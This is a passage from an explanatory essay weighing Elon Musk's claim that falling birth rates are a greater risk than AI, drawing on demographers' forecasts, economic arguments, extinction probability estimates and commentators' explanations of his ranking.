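The demographers CNN interviewed that year made much the same objection. Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN's Population Division, said that some countries were shrinking but the world was not, as Christensen reported in *Elon Musk thinks the population will collapse. Demographers say it's not happening*. Kenneth Johnson of the University of New Hampshire would not call the decline in American births a collapse either. Part of it was a fall in teenage births, which he said most demographers would welcome.

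Jonathan Last criticized Musk despite sharing his worry about falling fertility, on which he had written a book. In The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Is An Idiot*, he complained that nobody would take the subject seriously with Musk talking about population collapse, which "is not a thing". Last expected the population to peak in 50 to 100 years and then decline slowly, which he still thought dangerous. He explicitly declined to address Musk's comparison of risks.

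These objections rule out a collapse in the next few decades. They are much weaker against the claim that "if these trends continue, humanity will cease to exist", because a projection that stops in 2100 can't refute a claim about what happens if the trends never change. Forecasts have also moved closer to Musk's view. The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, and CNN's article, written only four years ago, gave a forecast of world fertility falling to 2.1 by 2050.

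### From fewer workers to failing economies

Ageing is the best-supported part of the economic argument. In countries with shrinking populations, the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 17.3% in 2025 to 30.9% in 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). Fewer workers will have to support more pensioners. Musk has described the result as civilization ending "with all of us in adult diapers".

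Musk has not explained how becoming older and poorer would make a country collapse. According to the IMF's article, low birth rates also have economic benefits, because smaller families free money for research and new technology and more women take paid work. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who are as pessimistic about fertility as anyone quoted here, name slow growth as the main economic consequence. Slow growth would be a serious loss, but countries have gone through long periods of it without collapsing.

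Immigration can make up for low birth rates in some places. William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, told CNN that the United States could "open the faucet" whenever it wanted. Musk's answer is "from where?", and he has a point about the world as a whole, since migration doesn't add people to it. His answer is weaker for this century, because the UN expected in 2022 that Africa alone would add more than two billion people by 2100.

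A culture can shrink without dying out. In the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that there were only about 50 million Japanese in the early 1900s, fewer than the 70 million projected, as of 2022, for 2100. But a country whose population keeps halving, as South Korea's might, is in a different position.

The strongest academic case for concern is in *After the Spike* (2025), in which Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the past two centuries of rapid population growth will look like a spike on a graph, with a steep fall after the rise. They think progress comes from large, connected populations. Everyone benefits from a vaccine or a better crop variety once somebody has discovered it, so each person gains from living among many others who might make discoveries. Even if nothing fails, a smaller population would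 make fewer discoveries, and everyone left would be worse off than they would have been.

Spears and Geruso agree with Musk that fertility will probably stay low, but they expect depopulation to begin in the later part of this century, and the harm they describe is mostly progress that never happens. Musk's advice was to "have kids", whereas they want childcare, parental leave and more respect for the work of caring, while preserving reproductive freedom. However, they also find that such policies barely change lifetime births, which is a problem for their proposal.

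Alexander doubts that the loss of ideas will matter much by 2100. He argues that the world has about ten times as many researchers as in the early 1900s, yet science moves no faster because the easy discoveries have already been made. If the growing difficulty of discovery slows innovation to 10% of its present rate by 2100, a 30% fall in population would only lower that to 7%. This is a reasonable reply for one century, but it is weaker against Spears and Geruso, who worry about a decline with no obvious stopping point.

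### The last people

At a constant fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 0.71 times the size of the one before. A population of 10 billion would fall to 1 billion after about seven generations, or some 200 years if a generation lasts thirty years. It would fall to 10 million by about year 600, and the last person would die after roughly two thousand years. Population momentum would delay these dates a little. So Musk is correct that any fertility rate below replacement, held for long enough, ends in extinction.

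The difficulty is assuming that a low average birth rate will be "held for long enough". Much can change over centuries (six hundred years ago there was no printing press or contraceptive pill), and even the long-range study in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) stops at 2300. A constant average also conceals differences between groups. Alexander gives the example of the Amish, who have about seven children per family and double in number every twenty years. At that rate, there would be about 450 million of them by 2250, a little under half of all Americans. He offers this half-jokingly, and it has the same weakness as Musk's extrapolation, since Amish children may start leaving or having smaller families. But a single large group that keeps its children and stays above 2.1 children per woman would be enough to prevent extinction, the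 last step in Musk's argument.

### What AI does to the argument

In the same Riyadh appearance, Musk forecast that by 2040 there would be more than 10 billion humanoid robots, outnumbering people, at $20,000 to $25,000 each. They would cost at least $200 trillion in total, nearly twice the world's annual output, so the forecast deserves some scepticism. But even 1% of it would be 100 million robots, and South Korea expects to lose only about 15 million people by 2072. If Musk is even roughly right about robots, a shortage of workers will not bring down civilization. Alexander thought it odd to fear both labour shortages and mass technological unemployment: "You really have to choose one or the other." Musk has in effect chosen unemployment, since he told the governors in 2017 that robots would do everything better than us.

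AI that can do research would weaken the case in *After the Spike* as well, because discoveries would depend less on the number of people. It would not directly address the last step, because robots don't have human children. Musk said in Riyadh that if people are not born, humanity will cease to exist and every other policy becomes meaningless. AI might also lower fertility further. If modern life has made it easier to go without children, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect, machines that provide labour and company could make it easier still, although they could also give parents more time and money.

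But the last step takes centuries, and it requires that nothing in that time changes how people live, reproduce or age. Alexander gave only a 5 to 10% chance that the world would reach 2100 without being transformed by AI or genetic engineering, so he thought it pointless to worry about the population in 2100. Musk's Riyadh forecast is faster still, with AI matching all of humanity before a child born that day would finish primary school.

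## How commentators explained the ranking

Musk expects AI to match all of humanity within a few years, so his ranking of falling birth rates above it as a risk seems odd. Some readers concluded that he had come to fear AI less. But he may never have changed his mind, and may only have been talking about different time scales or assuming that AI would be safe. Defenders of his similar claim about climate change relied on arithmetic, while critics pointed to his money and politics. Most of these commentators were writing about births or the climate, so few discussed AI directly.

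### Whether he had come to fear AI less

When Musk put low birth rates "at #1" in June 2022, Republic World wrote in its headline that he considered them "riskier than AI". In the article, it wrote that he saw them as a bigger risk than AI "taking over the world", although his tweet mentioned only "AI". Someone who saw only the headline could easily think he had stopped worrying about AI.

But AI seems to have dropped to second place because Musk's concern about population collapse had risen. His language about births had been getting stronger for a year. Three months before the tweet, he still named AI going wrong as one of three threats to humanity, and he did not say in any of his reported remarks from 2022 that AI had become safer.

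He also kept describing population collapse in superlatives after he resumed his warnings about AI. In August 2023, according to Jezebel, he shared a post that called it the biggest threat to civilization and added "Yes". Less than three months later, at Bletchley Park, he called AI potentially the most pressing existential risk. So the headline correctly reported the order he gave in June 2022, but it is poor evidence that he had become less afraid of AI.

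### Whether he had changed his mind at all

Perhaps Musk always thought that AI was the more immediate danger and that population collapse was the top risk only if AI turned out well. He came close to saying this in Shanghai in 2019 and in Riyadh in 2024.

Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from an article that doesn't argue for it. TAG24's *Elon Musk tweets about "the biggest threat to civilization"* covered a tweet in which Musk called population collapse the biggest threat without any condition, but linked to a video of his conversation with Jack Ma. TAG24 explained that the two men had agreed births would be the problem in roughly 20 years if AI was "nice". The tweet probably dates from late May 2022, when Musk began circulating a post about low American birth rates, according to Republic World. If so, he was still directing people to the conditional version about three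 weeks before he ranked the two risks outright.

The same condition, that AI is benevolent, doesn't fit the June tweet. "It's a bigger risk than AI" compares low birth rates with the danger from AI, and if AI is benevolent there is hardly any danger, so the comparison would be true but pointless.

A difference in time scale fits the June tweet better, since the extinction he predicted would take centuries, but it doesn't fit his later statements. In August 2022 he told the Nelk Boys that population collapse was the biggest threat "right now". The Post Millennial paraphrased him as putting it above "all other concerns". That would include AI, but the only other threat his hosts are reported to have named was nuclear war. In 2023 he warned that companies in Italy might not find enough workers. When the host objected that this was at least 50 or 60 years away, Musk replied, "I think it's even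 sooner than that", according to the New Statesman (2024).

The claim that Musk never changed his mind fits his statements from 2019 and 2024, and probably those at Bletchley Park, but not those from the summer of 2022.

### A small chance against a smaller one

In late August 2022 Musk tweeted that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". Berger (2022) noted in *Elon Musk might have it backwards* that Musk added in parentheses that warming was still a "major risk".

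In an online discussion of the tweet, one commenter argued that Musk's claim was weaker than it seemed. The commenter put the chance of climate change ending civilization below 5%, even if the world carried on as usual, and guessed that Musk's own figure was lower still. Low birth rates would then need only a small chance of ending civilization to be the bigger risk. If the chance from warming were 0.1%, for example, a 0.5% chance from low birth rates would be five times as large. This is a fair defence of comparing the risks this way, but it gives no reason to believe either number.

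The same defence works against AI only if the risk from AI is also small. Musk estimated that risk at 10 to 20%, but others have given much lower estimates. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) described a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 "superforecasters", people with records of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 subject experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%.

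Low birth rates would take centuries to end humanity, so they can do so only if AI has not ended it first. Let *a* be the chance that AI ends humanity, and *b* the chance that low birth rates do if AI does not. Low birth rates are the more likely cause of extinction only if *b*(1 − *a*) is greater than *a*, that is, if *b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

| Source of the AI estimate | Chance that AI ends humanity (*a*) | Chance that birth rates must exceed (*b*) |
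| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 3.1% |
| Musk, lower figure | 10% | 11% |
| Musk, upper figure | 20% | 25% |

In the two rows for Musk, AI "going bad" means extinction, but he specified that only for the 20% figure, in 2025. To rank population collapse above a 20% risk from AI, he would have to think that people who had survived AI still had more than a one in four chance of dying out for lack of children. He has never given a number for that chance. He also gave his AI estimate two years after the June 2022 tweet, so the table doesn't prove that he contradicted himself at the time. But the defence suits someone who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone, and by 2025 Musk put the chance of that at 20%.

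### Severity, time and reversibility

The table compares only the likelihood of extinction. The order can change depending on how severe the damage must be to count, how far ahead one looks, and whether people could undo the damage.

Birth rates could rank first if economic decline counts as a risk to civilization, because some ageing and slower growth are close to certain, but the case for this is much weaker if only extinction counts. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the claim that underpopulation could cause extinction "100% false", while accepting that it could make life unpleasant in some countries. The economist Robin Hanson, who liked Musk's climate tweet, called it "a trivial fact" that humanity will shrink and go extinct if average fertility stays below replacement, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*. Alexander doesn't expect fertility to stay that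 low for long enough to cause extinction.

Another way to judge severity is to count the people who would never exist, and Musk may do this. Nater (2023) reported in *Revealed* that he called *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues for giving great weight to future generations, "a close match for my philosophy". On this view, a slow population decline could be very severe because it could prevent tens of billions of lives. But extinction caused by AI would prevent those lives too and also kill everyone alive at the time, so counting future people does not by itself justify ranking low birth rates above AI.

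The choice of time horizon matters even more. The UN expects about 10 billion people in 2100, so before then even a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI is larger than any plausible chance from low birth rates. The decline comes later. In the economist Dean Spears's modelling, if world fertility settles at 1.66 in the next century, about two billion people remain in 2400, according to Nater (2025), in *Population collapse?*

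Over such a period, AI could overturn the forecast in either direction. The LessWrong user bistrofan described this as a dilemma for the forum's own community. If AI destroys humanity in the next century or two, birth rates are a negligible issue, and if it goes well, artificial wombs and robots that raise children could make natural birth rates irrelevant. The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, was less sure that a good outcome would help. He thought that if robots did nearly all the work, people might have large families because family life had become the centre of everything, or they might have so many amusements that fertility fell further.

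Sumner also offered a reason not to dismiss birth rates. He argued that governments should not run up debts on the assumption that AI will make everyone rich, because AI might disappoint. The same caution justifies preparing for a shrinking population, though not ranking it above AI.

The best support for putting birth rates first comes from the job market. In a paper reported by Fortune (2024), the economist David Autor argued that rich countries would run out of workers before they ran out of jobs, unless they made massive changes to immigration policy. He pointed out that everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 had already been born. His argument addresses the fear that AI will cause mass unemployment, but not the fear that it will kill people. Musk can't easily use it even about jobs, given his own forecasts about robots.

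One reason to rank AI as the greater risk is that population decline might be easier to reverse. Each generation could in principle have more children than the last, although Spears and Geruso note that no country has returned to above replacement level after its lifetime birth rate fell below 1.9. People who lost control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves might never regain it. Musk gave much the same reason when he argued to the governors for early regulation.

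The two risks may also overlap. The Institute for Family Studies described a fear that AI could "erase us by making people choose not to have children". If that happened, part of the danger Musk attributes to birth rates would come from AI.

### His companies, climate change and pronatalism

GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) said Musk had "long played it both ways on AI", warning about it while investing in it. His company xAI released its first model to testers within days of the Bletchley Park summit. That same week he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would mainly be a "force for good" but could be "the most destructive force in history".

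This conflict of interest is real, but it explains the ranking poorly. Musk put birth rates first in 2022, before xAI existed, and called AI the greatest near-term threat in 2024, when xAI was reportedly raising money. If he had been protecting xAI, he should have played down AI's risks once he owned the company. He says he is building AI anyway because he could not stop the race, only watch it or take part.

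There is better evidence that he used population collapse to play down climate change. In the week of his August 2022 tweet, as Berger noted, he told Reuters that the world needed oil and gas in the short term because "otherwise civilisation will crumble". The previous December, he had predicted that civilisation would crumble if people didn't have more children. But he also conceded that warming was a major risk, and he runs an electric-car company that benefits from concern about it. He could also have played down climate change without ranking population collapse above AI.

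Other critics connected Musk with pronatalism, the view that people should have more children and policy should encourage it. In *Elon Musk and others urging people to have more kids*, Ma (2024) grouped him with JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president. Ma quoted the academics Emily Klancher Merchant and Win Brown, who called pronatalism "a Ponzi scheme" because it relies on new people to produce returns for those who came before. Musk replied that there was "something deeply misanthropic about these people".

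Politics may well explain why the subject attracted so much attention. By 2025 there were right-wing conferences devoted to pronatalism, according to Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025). Politics explains Musk's ranking less well, because he warned about population in 2017 and put AI first in the near term a week before the 2024 election, when flattering pronatalists would have been most useful. Commentators also mentioned his large family, as Population Matters did when it sent the "father-of-nine" a mock "Fake News Award".

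### The Texas grant

In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to the University of Texas at Austin. The foundation's tax filings listed the purpose only as supporting "research programs", but Bloomberg used interviews and academic documents to link the money to the Population Wellbeing Initiative, the research group that Spears directs. The university declined to comment, citing Texas donor privacy laws, according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility*. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations* reported that the gift was the foundation's largest to higher education. When a Twitter user praised Musk for the gift, he answered, "I care very much", according to Benzinga.

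Nater, writing for the campaign group Population Connection, complained in 2023 that Spears had not disclosed the gift in a *New York Times* article about depopulation or in the draft paper behind it. Population Matters' *After the Spike* (2025), a response to Spears and Geruso's book, suggested that the researchers' funding might explain their arguments. Neither group quotes a reply from the researchers about the money. Both groups campaign on the dangers of population growth, so they also have a stake in the dispute.

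The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, since readers should know who paid for research that supports the donor's view, but it doesn't show that the research is wrong. The researchers also differ from Musk on what to do. Their university's magazine, Life & Letters (2025), noted that they don't demand massive families. Even Nater credited Spears with being honest about the dangers of right-wing pronatalism and supporting free choice.

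The gift mainly suggests that Musk is sincere. It doesn't show which risk he thinks is greater, because he had given the same amount to AI safety research in 2015.

### Expert lists of threats

Organisations that study global catastrophes usually include AI in their lists and leave out population decline. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making. The abstract of *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* gives advanced AI as an example of a man-made risk, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and doesn't mention birth rates.

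In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a much broader list of 17 threats to health. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reported that the commission judged only two to have "extinction potential" before 2100, both at low probability. These were nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to make biological weapons. The other 15 range from obesity to income inequality. Population decline is not on the list, and the nearest entry is "unhealthy aging".

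The commission had planned to examine "demographic changes and inverted population pyramids" among other threats, according to IHME (2022), the health research institute whose director co-chaired the commission. The other co-chair, Natalia Kanem, used to run the UN's population agency.

However, the commission's method made it hard for falling births to qualify. It measured threats by the years of healthy life that people would lose by 2100 and that policy could still save, and people who are never born lose no healthy years. Dockrill even reports slower population growth as one of the ways better education would reduce the burden of disease. The list is therefore decent evidence against a demographic catastrophe this century but has little bearing on Musk's longer-term claim.

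The commission used the 2022 tournament's figures for AI extinction, 0.4% and 3%, which predate the recent advances in AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Anderson. At that level, low birth rates would be the more likely cause of extinction only if they had more than an 11% chance of ending humanity after it survived those ten years.
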